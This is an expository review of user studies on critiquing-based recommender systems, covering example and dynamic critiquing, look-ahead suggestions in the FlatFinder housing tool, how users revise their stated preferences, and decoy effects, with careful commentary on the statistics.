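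Thirty-six people, most of them students, tried both example critiquing and dynamic critiquing. They used one to choose a tablet computer from a catalogue of 55 and the other to choose a digital camera from a catalogue of 64. When they saw the full catalogue, 86% kept the choice they had made with example critiquing and 47% kept the one they had made with dynamic critiquing. They needed 2.1 cycles with example critiquing and 7.6 with dynamic critiquing, but spent about four minutes with each. The number of cycles is a poor measure of effort here because example critiquing showed seven products per cycle and dynamic critiquing showed one.

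The participants' explanations suggest that composing their own critiques was not the main reason people chose better with example critiquing. Of the 24 reasons they gave for preferring it, 11 were about seeing more products at once, 5 were about freedom and control in general, and only 3 were about the critiquing form. Thirteen of the 36 participants preferred dynamic critiquing, often because they liked the suggested critiques or found the system simpler.

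So Chen ran a follow-up with 36 new people, in which both systems showed one product at the start and seven after each critique. The gap disappeared:

| System | Products shown at the start | Products shown after a critique | Compound critiques | Decision accuracy | Cycles | Minutes | Felt effort (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example critiquing | 7 | 7 | user-initiated | 86% | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
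| Dynamic critiquing | 1 | 1 | system-suggested | 47% | 7.6 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Example critiquing, modified | 1 | 7 | user-initiated | 47% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Dynamic critiquing, modified | 1 | 7 | system-suggested | 53% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

None of the differences between the two modified systems is statistically significant, but the systems may still differ. The reported test statistic implies that the true difference in accuracy could be anywhere from about 12 points in favor of user-initiated critiques to about 23 points in favor of suggested ones. Even a 12-point advantage for user-initiated critiques would be far smaller than the original gap of 39 points. The trial also compared only compound critiques, because users of both systems could make unit critiques themselves. Users of the modified dynamic system made unit critiques more often than they picked a suggestion, though not significantly.

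Chen then compared each system with its modified version. To avoid practice effects, she used only the 18 people who had started with each system. In example critiquing, 14 of the 18 (78%) kept their choice when the system opened with seven products, compared with 7 of 18 (39%) when it opened with one. The number of cycles hardly differed. In dynamic critiquing, showing seven products instead of one after each critique cut the average session from 9.9 cycles to 1.5 and from 5 minutes to 3.2. Accuracy rose from 33% to 50%, but the difference is not significant with groups this small.

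The original result therefore seems to depend more on what the user could see than on who composed the critique. The opening screen might matter because someone who sees seven cameras may find the right one immediately. If not, she can compare them to learn what is on offer and choose which one to critique. Someone who sees only one camera has to start from whichever one the program picked.

But the difference between 78% and 39% is weaker evidence for the opening screen than it appears. The two groups took part in separate trials, so Chen did not assign people to them at random. The 39% also comes from 18 people, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 17% and 64%.

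The accuracy measure may also favor large displays. Someone who used the original example critiquing system for an average number of cycles saw up to 22 products, more than a third of the catalogue, compared with 9 to 12 for the other three systems. A person who has already rejected a third of the catalogue is less likely to find something they prefer among the rest. Seeing more products is a benefit, but it has little to do with critiquing and would shrink in a shop with 50,000 products.

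Chen's figures also show that people kept their choices more often in their second session than in their first. Across the four systems, participants kept 36 of 72 first choices after reviewing the catalogue, compared with 48 of 72 second choices. The rate rose in every system, though only slightly in one. Participants may have learned to search better. But by then they also knew they would have to review the entire catalogue, and some may have had less patience for it the second time. The measure can't distinguish between these explanations.

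### How much work it feels like

The time a search takes and the number of critiquing cycles are poor measures of how hard people find it. People who began with seven products spent about a minute and a half longer than people who began with one, yet they rated the effort lower (1.9 against 2.7 on a five-point scale). Chen pooled the data from 90 participants in three trials and found almost no correlation between the time people took and the effort they reported (0.06). The correlation between cycles and reported effort was only slightly higher (0.15).

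Felt effort had a much stronger correlation with confidence (−0.53). People who were sure of their choice tended to say that finding it had been easy, perhaps because they judged the effort by the result. Felt effort also had a strong negative correlation with willingness to use the system again (−0.62), while the number of cycles had almost no correlation with it. A designer who removes a cycle but makes users less sure of their choice may therefore lose more users than she gains.

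Confidence is only a rough guide to accuracy, however. The correlation between them was 0.36, so whether people kept their choice accounts for about 13% of the variation in confidence. The correlation may arise because good choices make people confident, or because confident people are less willing to switch.

### When users can pick a critique or write one

Users said that making their own critiques gave them control, and that suggested critiques were quick and drew their attention to trade-offs. Chen therefore built a hybrid that showed three suggested compound critiques above a form for self-made ones, and had 18 new participants use it.

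The 18 participants made an average of 2.5 critiques of their own and picked 1.1 of the suggested ones, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Sixteen made at least one critique of their own, and eight picked at least one suggestion. More than half of their own critiques covered a single attribute, and about a third were compound, covering up to seven. In the end, 83% of participants finished their session with a critique of their own. Chen infers that suggestions are more useful early on, when people know less about the products and what they want.

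Twelve of the 18 hybrid users (67%) kept their choice, compared with 50% and 39% of the people who had used the two modified systems first, but these differences are not significant. The hybrid did increase confidence, and its users again spent more time (5.5 minutes, compared with about 3) without reporting more effort. Like the modified systems, it opened with a single product, so if its higher accuracy is real, opening that way does not necessarily lead to poor choices.

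People may have written their own critiques partly because the suggestions didn't match what they wanted to say. Dynamic critiquing ignores what the user has asked for when it generates suggestions. Chen and Pu developed a method that groups the remaining products by their trade-offs, favors the groups that suit the user's preference model, and displays each group under a title such as "cheaper and longer battery life, but slightly slower".

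Chen first tested the method by replaying sessions in which people had composed their own critiques. Its suggestions matched about two-thirds of what people had said, and she estimated that it could have saved them 21% of their cycles, compared with 7% to 10% for the older methods.

Chen and Pu then gave 44 people one of two hybrids. Users of the version with the new suggestions picked 2.0 of them on average and wrote 1.7 critiques of their own. With the Dublin suggestions, the figures were 1.1 and 3.7. The new suggestions cut the average session from 6.0 minutes to 4.1 and the average number of pages visited from 10.6 to 6.2. Accuracy was 59% with the new suggestions and 68% with the Dublin ones, but the difference was not significant.

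People with the new suggestions had an average of 54 products on their screens over a session, counting repeats, while the others had 22. They were still no more likely to keep their choices, which suggests that seeing more products isn't enough to make people keep them.

Good suggestions saved users work without measurably changing accuracy. They also changed the evidence the program received. Users composed fewer than half as many critiques, and more of what the program learned came from their choices on a menu it had built from its own estimate of their preferences. If that estimate leaves out something the user cares about, the menu will tend to leave it out too, and a user in a hurry may not open the form.

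### When nothing matches the critique

Rana and colleagues studied what happens when nothing in a catalogue meets the user's wishes, and whether it helps if the program already knows something about the user's taste. Their 228 participants, mostly students in Toronto, each first selected ten restaurants they might like. They then had to search a catalogue of 3,628 restaurants for one that suited an occasion such as a formal lunch with a client.

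In each of five rounds, participants saw three restaurants and could change their requirements on price, distance, cuisine and type of place. For half of the participants, the program picked at random among the restaurants that met the requirements. For the other half, it picked the ones most similar to the ten restaurants in the person's profile. At the end, everyone chose one of the restaurants they had seen.

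Among people with random suggestions, 46% reached a dead end at least once, where no restaurant met their requirements, compared with 35% of people with personalized suggestions. The restaurant people eventually chose first appeared in round 3.5 on average with random suggestions and in round 2.8 with personalized ones. People with personalized suggestions also made slightly fewer critiques, but that difference was not significant.

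The saving is smaller than it looks because it doesn't count the work of building the profile. These figures also don't show that people chose better. Participants saw at most 15 restaurants, less than half a percent of the catalogue, and never got to review the rest. The lunch was also fictional, so they didn't have to eat at the restaurant they chose.

When no restaurants matched their criteria, people in the study most often got results again by raising the price range, adding cuisines or accepting a longer distance. A program that treats every critique as a preference would infer that these people had come to like expensive restaurants far away. They had shown only that they would accept such restaurants when nothing else matched.

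A lack of critiques is just as hard to interpret. In the second round, people who got random suggestions added to their list of unwanted cuisines 32 times, and people who got personalized suggestions did so 18 times. The program had assigned people to the two groups at random, so there is no reason to think the second group had fewer dislikes. They had probably seen less food they disliked. How often people complain about something therefore depends partly on how often the program shows it to them, and a system that already serves someone well will collect fewer critiques from them.

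### When a longer search may be a better one

All of these studies treat more time and more cycles as worse. That makes sense for someone buying a camera, but less for someone looking for music. *MusicBot* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot that plays songs and accepts critiques such as "I need lower energy" by text or voice. Forty-five people used two versions of it to find five songs for a subway ride or a birthday party. One version took only user-initiated critiques, while the other also had a button for asking the bot for a suggestion.

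With the button, people took longer (7.0 minutes, compared with 5.4), took more conversational turns (16 against 12) and listened to more songs (13 against 11). They also felt that finding a song took more effort. They rated the songs they chose almost the same in both versions, slightly above four stars out of five. In Chen's camera and tablet trials, the hybrid also took longer, but it did not feel harder to use.

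Jin and colleagues suggest that the longer sessions may reflect greater engagement, though the higher effort ratings are some evidence against this. People who preferred the suggestions said that they sometimes didn't know what they wanted to hear, got tired of composing critiques, or liked being surprised. Only 24 of the 45 used the suggestions. On average, a suggested critique led to a song the user kept 45% of the time, compared with 28% for a self-made one. The suggestions may have been better, or people may have written their own critiques when they were looking for something specific, which is harder to find.

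In *Critiquing for Music Exploration in Conversational Recommender Systems*, Cai, Jin and Chen (2021) asked 107 people recruited online to discover as many types of music as possible and put together a playlist of 20 songs. A third could make only their own critiques. Another third also got suggestions that followed their tastes, and the rest got suggestions meant to broaden their tastes. The bot sometimes offered these suggestions unprompted.

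Conversations averaged 53 and 54 turns with the two kinds of suggestion, compared with 43 without suggestions. People who got the broadening suggestions rated the songs as more diverse than people who got none, and people who got suggestions that followed their tastes reported more happy surprises. But the playlists were much alike in all three groups. They contained about three genres that were new to the listener, and the ratings did not differ significantly.

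The bot's suggestions strongly influenced how people arrived at those playlists. In the group whose suggestions followed their tastes, 52% of the songs people liked came after a critique the bot suggested unprompted, and 32% came after one of their own. When the bot asked something like "Compared to the last song, would you like a lower tempo?", these users said yes 92% of the time. Answering yes takes one click, and people had 20 songs to find, so many of them may have agreed just to hear what came next. A preference model that gives such a yes the same weight as a typed request for slower music will probably overestimate how much the listener cares about tempo.

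## How stated preferences appear and change during a session

People who use a critiquing tool usually finish with a different set of stated preferences than they started with. They add preferences about attributes they hadn't mentioned and replace some they stated earlier.

Both changes were common among users of FlatFinder, a tool that students in Lausanne used to look for housing. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006), in *The Lookahead Principle for Preference Elicitation*, report that people who used the basic version began with 3.0 preferences on average and made 6.0 critiques, of which 2.7 were about a new attribute and 3.3 changed a preference they had already stated. They finished with 4.9 preferences, but would have had 5.7 if they had kept them all, so they seem to have dropped some.

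A program that learns from critiques should treat a newly mentioned attribute differently from a change to an earlier preference. When a user first mentions an attribute, the program's model of her preferences was incomplete, but what it contained may still be right. When she changes an earlier preference, either she no longer wants what she asked for or she never stated it precisely.

### Preferences that need an example to bring them out

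People leave some preferences unstated partly because nothing on the screen brings them to mind. Viappiani and colleagues describe a shopper who asks for a cheap laptop and sees only models that weigh about three kilograms. She may never think to ask for a lighter one, and so may buy a laptop when the catalogue has another that would suit her better.

Their remedy is to show a few extra items next to the best matches. They choose these items on the assumption that users avoid unnecessary effort. In their prototype, stating a preference took two selections and two clicks. A user will state a preference about an attribute only if she sees options that differ on it, would seriously consider them, and doesn't already find them at the top of the ranking. This leads to the look-ahead principle, which is to show items that are not the best under the current preference model but are likely to become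 the best if the user states one more preference.

The student's housing search illustrates the calculation. The student has asked only for a low rent, and the program must select what to show alongside option 1, the 400-franc room.

The recommender first works out which options beat which. One option beats another if it is at least as good on every stated preference and better on at least one. Since the student has mentioned only rent, each option loses to all the cheaper ones. Viappiani and his co-authors treat an option as a possible best choice once no other option beats it. A new preference can make an option a possible best choice only if the option does better on that preference than every option that used to beat it, and no worse than any option it tied with.

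For each attribute the student hasn't mentioned, the program then estimates δ, the probability that a preference about it would have this effect. Option 4, the 600-franc studio, is five minutes from the university, while the two cheaper options are 17 and 32 minutes away. If the student wants to live within some number of minutes, option 4 beats both of them when her limit is between 5 and 17. That interval covers 12 minutes of the catalogue's 30-minute range, which gives a probability of 0.4. The program assigns equal probability to her wanting a minimum distance instead, which wouldn't help option 4, so it halves the 0.4 to 0.2. Option 4 also differs from both cheaper options in type and in being unfurnished, and in the example δ is 0.5 for each of those attributes.

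Finally, the program allows for the possibility that the student has no preference about an attribute. If P is the probability that she has one, then

chance of becoming a possible best choice = 1 − (1 − Pδ for type) × (1 − Pδ for distance) × (1 − Pδ for furnishing)

With P at 0.5 for every attribute, option 4 gets 1 − 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.49. The other options do worse:

| Option | Rent | δ for type | δ for distance | δ for furnishing | Chance |
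|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 600 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 600 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 650 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 700 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Option 4 is also the one the student would pick if she saw the whole list. The program would show it to her before she mentioned distance or furniture.

Simpler methods choose less well in this example. One looks for extreme values and might show option 6, which is only two minutes from the university but costs 700 francs and is furnished. Another looks for the option most unlike the one on display and would pick option 5, although option 3 is also an unfurnished apartment, costs less and is closer. A third picks the option that the fewest others beat. It would show option 2, a furnished room like the first but more expensive and farther away.

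The calculation depends on guesses about which attributes people care about. A designer who knows that nearly every student cares about distance should raise P for that attribute. To show several items, the program adds them one at a time, each time choosing the item that most increases the chance that at least one in the group succeeds.

### Do look-ahead examples work?

Viappiani and his co-authors first tested the method on simulated users. Each had nine preferences, stated one at the start, and looked at five extra items per cycle. In a catalogue of 200 items, look-ahead examples brought out more than 90% of the hidden preferences. Varied examples brought out 54%, extreme ones 22% and random ones 5%. However, the simulation used the method's own assumption that users state a preference exactly when doing so would make a displayed item the best choice, so it shows that the calculation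 is sound if people behave that way.

Real users also stated more preferences when they saw look-ahead examples. *Stimulating Preference Expression using Suggestions* reports a 2005 trial by Viappiani, Faltings and colleagues in which 27 people used the basic version of FlatFinder and another 27 used a version with these examples. The first group added 0.6 preferences on average and the second added 2.1, in about the same number of cycles. FlatFinder was also open to students on the web in the winter of 2004–2005, and logs from 63 active users show a smaller difference (0.6 against 1.5). Both online versions displayed six flats at a time, so display size can't explain that difference.

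Of the 27 people in the basic group in the 2005 trial, 15 then searched again with look-ahead examples and 12 declined to continue. The researchers report that 77% of those who continued found a flat they liked better, and they take this as a strong sign that the preference model had become more accurate. But the trial had no group that searched again with the basic version, and some people might have found a better flat that way too.

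Viappiani and colleagues also checked 100 session logs to see what was on the screen when people stated a preference. In 79% of cases, at least one displayed flat already met the new preference, wholly or in part. The researchers conclude that people tend to state a preference when they see something that satisfies it.

The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least one of six flats will often satisfy a preference by chance. If a quarter of the flats in a catalogue are studios, a random set of six has an 82% chance of including one. A better test is how often a new preference turned a displayed flat into a possible best choice, as the look-ahead principle predicts. Among cases where a displayed flat met the new preference, this happened 47% of the time with the basic version, 60% when the program had chosen flats for this purpose, and 42% with a variant that compared flats by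 their total scores. These differences are modest, and we can't tell from the logs what a person would have said if shown other flats.

The main trial tested whether people also made better choices. Forty students, many of whom had searched for a flat in the area before, used both versions of FlatFinder. One group began with the basic version and the other with the look-ahead version. Afterwards, everyone went through all 100 flats and said which was best.

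| | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic version first** | basic | look-ahead |
| Decision accuracy | 45% | 80% |
| Preferences stated | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Critiquing cycles | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| **Look-ahead version first** | look-ahead | basic |
| Decision accuracy | 72% | 67% |
| Preferences stated | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Critiquing cycles | 4.1 | 6.3 |

Viappiani and colleagues report that look-ahead examples improved decision accuracy "by up to 78%". This is a relative increase. In the group that began with the basic version, accuracy rose from 45% to 80%, or 35 percentage points.

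Some of that increase may come from practice, since these people were searching the same catalogue for the second time. The researchers argue against this because the other group also searched twice and did not improve. But that group moved from the stronger version to the basic one, so practice could have offset part of the loss from switching. A third group that used the basic version twice would show how much practice alone helps.

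Comparing only the first searches avoids the problem. In those searches, accuracy was 45% with the basic version and 72% with look-ahead examples. That 27-point gap would be a large benefit if it were real, but with about 20 people in each group, a gap that big would arise by chance nearly one time in ten.

It is also unclear whether people chose better because they stated more preferences. Among people who missed their best flat in the first search, 83% of those who stated more preferences the second time found it, compared with 45% of the others. These percentages are consistent with five people out of six and five out of eleven, so one or two different choices would have changed the result considerably. A test of whether the additional preferences explained the gain was inconclusive (p = 0.14). Viappiani and his co-authors suspect that the examples also led people to state better preferences.

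The group that began with look-ahead examples stated 5.4 preferences in the first search but only 4.5 in the second, when the examples were gone. These people probably hadn't stopped caring about any attribute between searches. They spent about half as long on the second search, so they may have been in a hurry, or nothing on the screen may have reminded them. A program that had data from only the second search would have had a poorer model of the same people. A user's failure to mention an attribute is weak evidence that she doesn't care about it.

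### Preferences that people revise

In a 2005 trial, Pu and Chen looked more closely at how people change preferences they have already stated. The trial followed up the earlier comparison between critiquing and a sortable list. It is reported in *Integrating tradeoff support in product search tools for E-commerce sites*, and Chen's thesis gives a full account. The 28 participants, of ten nationalities, searched a catalogue of 100 apartments and could state preferences about six attributes: type, price, area, bathroom, kitchen and distance to work.

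The participants first looked for their favorite apartment with the critiquing function switched off. They then used critiques to carry out four trade-off tasks, which the program adapted to the apartment each person had picked. Someone who had picked a 500-franc room of 20 square meters might have to find:

1. a cheaper one that was worse on only one attribute
2. a bigger one that was worse on only one attribute
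3. one that was 100 francs cheaper and worse on up to two attributes
4. one that was five square meters bigger and worse on up to two attributes

Next, they chose the best of the apartments they had found, including their original favorite, and stated their preferences again. Finally, they reviewed the whole catalogue and said whether they still preferred that choice.

| | Before the tasks | After the tasks |
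|---|---|---|
| Had found their final choice | 18% | 75% |
| Certainty about preferences (−5 to 5) | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Confidence in the choice | 68.6% | 77.1% |
| Number of stated preferences | 5.25 | 5.5 |
| Average weight of a preference | 6.52 | 6.78 |

All 28 people changed at least one value or weight, and most did so for at least two attributes. The first three differences in the table are statistically significant and the last two are not. Five people had picked their final choice at the start, another 16 found it through the tasks, and the remaining seven saw it only when they reviewed the catalogue.

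People in this trial mostly revised preferences and hardly added any. Chen attributes this to their being familiar with apartment hunting and having strong preferences from the beginning. But they also had little room to add more, because they began with preferences about 5.25 of the six attributes on average. FlatFinder's users had much more room, since they began with about three preferences and the system had ten attributes.

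The trial had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from making trade-offs. If another 28 people had spent the same time scrolling through the list, some would have found a better apartment too. People may also have stuck with their second choice partly because they had just made it.

A better choice doesn't prove that a preference changed. A renter who wants a large, cheap room near work may find a better one on her second try while still wanting the same things.

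The tasks may have affected which preferences people revised. An instruction to find something cheaper draws attention to price and implies that a better apartment may exist. If people mostly revised their preferences about the attributes that the tasks mentioned, the instructions are a likely cause. If they revised their other preferences just as often, it is more plausible that they learned from the apartments. Either way, the trial shows what can happen when people work through four trade-offs, not how often users revise their preferences when searching on their own.

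The finding that everyone changed something is the least informative. Chen reports it as highly significant, but only against a baseline of nobody changing anything. Each person restated about five preferences, each with a value and a weight, or roughly ten entries. If imprecision alone gave each entry a 30% chance of coming out differently, 97% of people would still change at least one.

The increases in certainty and confidence are more consistent with learning, because random errors would not be expected to raise the averages. But people can become more confident without choosing better. *Evaluating product search and recommender systems* (Pu, Chen and Kumar, 2008) reports an example from the earlier comparison with the sortable list. Over all the tasks, the 22 participants made about 60% fewer errors with critiquing than with the list, yet more of them felt sure of their answers when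 they used the list. Several said the critiquing tool was hiding something from them.

Pu and colleagues then tested a display that kept the seven recommended apartments prominent and added the other 43 in small type. Among 20 new participants, average confidence rose from about 87% to 94%. The number of errors hardly changed (ten with the old display, eight with the new), and people rarely used the apartments in small type. In the 28-person trial, too, some of the added confidence may have come simply from seeing more of the catalogue.

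### Separating revision from noise

To know how much people revise their preferences, we need to know how much their answers vary when nothing has changed their minds. The best evidence comes from people rating the same films twice. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between their two ratings is 0.56 to 0.82 points. If every change were exactly one point, people would have changed between 31% and 67% of their ratings.

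This inconsistency limits what a recommender can achieve. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, a study on a commercial film site, uses the term "magic barrier" for the lowest error any algorithm could reach. Even a perfect model of someone's taste will make errors if the person's ratings vary.

Asking people to rate items a second time can also help. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) developed a method that uses the second ratings to clean up the first, and found that it made recommendations much more accurate. Because people won't rate everything twice, the researchers also studied how much re-rating only some items helps.

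But higher accuracy doesn't show that the discarded ratings were mistakes. *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* criticizes researchers in this area for concentrating on accuracy, which they always test offline, and paying little attention to whether recommendations suit the individual. Someone who gives a film three stars in March and four in June may have been careless once, or may have come to like it more. A program that treats every such difference as noise will erase real changes of mind.

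The direction of a critique is probably more stable than a star rating. Someone who looks at an 800-franc apartment twice is unlikely to ask for a cheaper one the first time and a more expensive one the second. But the price limit she sets, or the weight she gives to price, may be as noisy as a rating. Researchers could test this by showing people the same reference item twice, some time apart, and comparing their critiques.

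The same idea would separate noise from revision in a trial like Pu and Chen's. Suppose that the price limit a renter states is the limit she has in mind at that moment plus a random error, and that the errors in her two statements are independent of each other and of any change in her actual limit. If E is the variance of an error and R is the variance of real revisions, then

variance of (second limit − first limit) = R + 2E

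A control group that restated its limits without searching in between would have no reason to revise them, so the variance of the difference between its first and second answers would be 2E. If the typical difference were 50 francs in the control group and 100 francs among people who searched, with no overall drift up or down, the variances would be 2,500 and 10,000. R would then be 7,500, so revision would account for three-quarters of the variance among people who searched.

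These figures would also tell a program how much to trust the later of two statements. With no other information about the renter, the best weights are

weight on the later statement = (R + E) / (R + 2E)

weight on the earlier statement = E / (R + 2E)

In this example, the later statement gets a weight of 0.875, so if the renter first sets a limit of 600 francs and then one of 700, the program should assume about 688. If the difference were all noise, it should assume the average, 650. The recency rule in incremental critiquing, which deletes the older of two contradictory critiques, would be right only if the later one contained no error.

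Without a control group, asking people to state a preference a third time can help show whether they revised it. Suppose many renters raise their limit from 600 to 700 francs during a search. If they say about 700 again a week later, they probably revised it. If their answers fall back toward 600, much of the change was noise or lasted only as long as the session.

Neither Pu and Chen's trial nor the FlatFinder trials made these comparisons. The rents people accepted are the best sign of a change in a consistent direction. In the group that started with the basic version of FlatFinder, the average rent of the chosen flat rose from 587 francs to 613 after people had seen look-ahead examples (p = 0.04). Viappiani and colleagues think these people discovered features they were willing to pay for. In the other group, the average rent fell from 527 francs to 477 in the second search, but that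 change was not significant.

Random errors in what people say they want would be as likely to lower the average rent as to raise it, so the increase in the first group probably reflects something they learned. But they may have been willing to pay 613 francs for the right flat from the start and just not have seen one. The increase alone doesn't show whether they came to care less about price, or whether the search uncovered a preference or created one.

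The evidence that users have unstated preferences is stronger than the evidence that they revise their preferences. Two separate groups of users added more preferences when the program showed them look-ahead examples. People probably revise their preferences too, but we can't tell from these trials how much of the change is real.

### What a program can learn from one early critique

Suppose the student's first critique of the 800-franc apartment is "cheaper, at most 600 francs". The program can rely on her wanting a lower rent, but it should treat the 600-franc limit as a first estimate. She may not know yet what she would have to give up to stay within it, and she might pay 650 for an apartment she really liked.

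Her critique doesn't show that price matters more to her than distance or furniture. In the supervised FlatFinder sessions, people stated about 60% as many preferences at the beginning as they had at the end, and the searches took only about eight minutes. A program that gives unmentioned attributes a weight of zero would be wrong about many of these people almost immediately. It would do better to treat those weights as unknown and show her a few flats that differ in those attributes.

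The program could learn more about how she weighs price from a trade-off, but only if she knows the alternatives. If she says "cheaper" before seeing the unfurnished apartment, which costs 600 francs instead of 800 but is 14 minutes from the university instead of seven, the program can't infer that she would accept the longer trip for the lower price.

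## Whether critiquing uncovers preferences or constructs them

Suppose the student sees both apartments and chooses the cheaper one. The program can infer that living seven minutes closer is worth at most 200 francs a month to her. But she may never have thought about what a minute was worth until she compared the two. Another program with other examples should arrive at about the same figure if she already had one in mind, but it might have led her to a different figure if she only settled on one during the comparison.

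### Three views of preference

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic repeats a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing" until he calls them.

Traditional economic theory assumes that people have preferences before anyone asks and that a good enough method will reveal them. Viappiani and colleagues make the same assumption when they define the purpose of search as finding the user's "target option", the one she most prefers. Decision accuracy as a measure also depends on this assumption, because a tool can only find or miss a target that already exists.

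Slovic argues that people construct their preferences, at least when choices are complex or unfamiliar. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) agree in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, where they compare measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology. In 1991, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff suggested a more moderate view, that people have a few basic values and must work out what those imply for each new question. Chen and Pu also deny that users have innate preferences and describe their critiquing tool as a means of "incremental construction". Pu co-wrote both this paper and the one about target options, so both assumptions appear in the work of one research group.

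In 2008, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson defended a third view, that context affects choices but people also have inherent preferences, even for products that don't exist yet. He argues that these preferences matter most when people experience something. A shopper may not know from the label whether she would like a "medium" pillow, but she will after a few nights. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his article, Simonson also argues that researchers overstated the role of construction by using methods likely to produce it. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) replies that theories of construction allow for stable preferences and that Simonson's notion of an inherent preference is unclear. It adds that context can affect the experience itself, so the shopper's opinion of the pillow may depend on context even after a few nights.

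Part of this dispute is about what "constructed" means. Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011), in *Values and preferences*, point out that it can mean that a preference changes with the context or that a person calculates it when choosing. They argue that all preferences are constructed in the first sense, because context influences nearly every part of a choice, but that the extent to which they are constructed in the second sense varies.

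Neither sense makes a preference arbitrary. A renter who always values a minute at seven francs still has to calculate which of two apartments she prefers. A diner who wants a quiet restaurant with his parents and a lively one with friends has good reasons for letting his preference depend on context. Anyone building a program to learn what people value should worry more about preferences that depend on things the person would consider irrelevant, such as the order of a list.

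The three views make different predictions about a critiquing session:

| View | If the same person had used a program with other examples or questions | Once she has lived with her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences exist beforehand | She would state about the same preferences, apart from random errors | She should still hold them, unless the item surprises her |
| People construct preferences when asked | Her preferences would differ in predictable ways, especially for unfamiliar items | Her verdict may still depend on the context |
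| Some preferences are inherent | Her preferences might differ at first | The differences should shrink |

Evidence that people revise their preferences during a search, as in the 28-person apartment trial, doesn't favor either of these views, because people may be responding to what they learn about the market. A better test is to change something that shouldn't affect their preferences and see whether their preferences change anyway.

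### When the question changes the answer

The best-known tests ask the same question in two ways. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, offering people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth 9 chips on average.

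People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the riskier one, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer one. A person with a fixed ranking of the bets should rank them the same way whether she is choosing or naming prices.

David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result but reproduced it. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can therefore learn to give consistent answers, but a renter gets little such training because she searches for an apartment only every few years and faces no penalty for contradicting herself.

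Part of the explanation is that people asked for a price seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little. In another experiment that Slovic reviews, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a dinner instead of money. An attribute seems to get more weight when it is in the same units as the answer.

The difference can be much larger when one attribute is clearly more important. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic asked people about two highway safety programs. One would cost $55 million and leave 500 casualties a year, and the other would cost $12 million and leave 570. When asked to choose between them, 67% preferred the program that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the two programs equally attractive. Someone who filled in $40 million as the cost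 of the first program, for example, would presumably reject it at $55 million. By this measure, only 4% preferred the first program.

Critiquing programs use both kinds of evidence. A user makes a choice when she picks "cheaper, but farther away", and she fills in a missing number when she says how much cheaper an apartment would have to be to make up for the distance. If the highway result carries over, her choice will give more weight to the attribute she considers most important than her number does. Averaging the two kinds of answer won't remove the disagreement, because most people's choices differ from their numbers in the same direction.

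Some answers may express attitudes rather than trade-offs. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that the sums people name in surveys on public issues mostly express attitudes. A renter who says "far too expensive" may likewise be expressing annoyance with landlords. A program that turns her annoyance into a weight on price will make it look more precise than it is.

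### Decoys and the order of a list

Other tests keep the question the same and change the options. Suppose the student can't decide between the 600-franc apartment and the 800-franc one, and the program adds a third that costs 850 francs and is eight minutes from the university. She has no reason to take the third, because the 800-franc apartment is cheaper and closer. But adding it may make the 800-franc apartment more appealing, because that apartment is now clearly better than one of the alternatives. The third apartment is a decoy, and psychologists call its influence the attraction effect or asymmetric dominance.

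Erich Teppan and Alexander Felfernig tested decoys with savings products in a paper for the *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, eds., 2011). Their first study had 535 valid sessions. In one task, people chose among three accounts that paid more interest the longer they locked up the money. One paid 4.4% for a six-month lock. When the researchers added an account that paid 4.3% for the same lock, the share choosing the 4.4% account rose by 12.1 percentage points. With decoys for the other two accounts, their shares rose by 1.5 and 6.8 points, but neither increase was statistically significant.

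In the second study, participants imagined investing 10,000 euros in real products from an Austrian consumer site. Account A paid 3% for two years and account B paid 3.77% for four.

| Option added | Chose A | Chose B | Chose the added option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 (66%) | 16 (34%) | – |
| Slightly worse version of A | 31 (63%) | 9 (18%) | 9 (18%) |
| Slightly worse version of B | 24 (48%) | 24 (48%) | 2 (4%) |
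| One year at 2.25%, to make A look like a compromise | 25 (53%) | 13 (28%) | 9 (19%) |
| Five years at 4%, to make B look like a compromise | 20 (37%) | 16 (30%) | 18 (33%) |

Teppan and Felfernig leave out the people who chose the added option and conclude that three of the four decoys worked. That comparison is unfair because people who took the five-year account might otherwise have chosen A or B, and the researchers can't tell which. If we count everyone, only the slightly worse version of B raised the share of the account it was meant to help, from 34% to 48%. With about 50 people in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in six.

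The attraction effect may vanish outside the laboratory. Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2021), in *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options*, ran an experiment on a flight booking site that recommended the cheapest and the fastest flights at the top of its results. For some searches, the site also recommended a flight that was clearly worse than one of those two but not the other. Across more than 140,000 searches, they found no general effect on which flights people picked.

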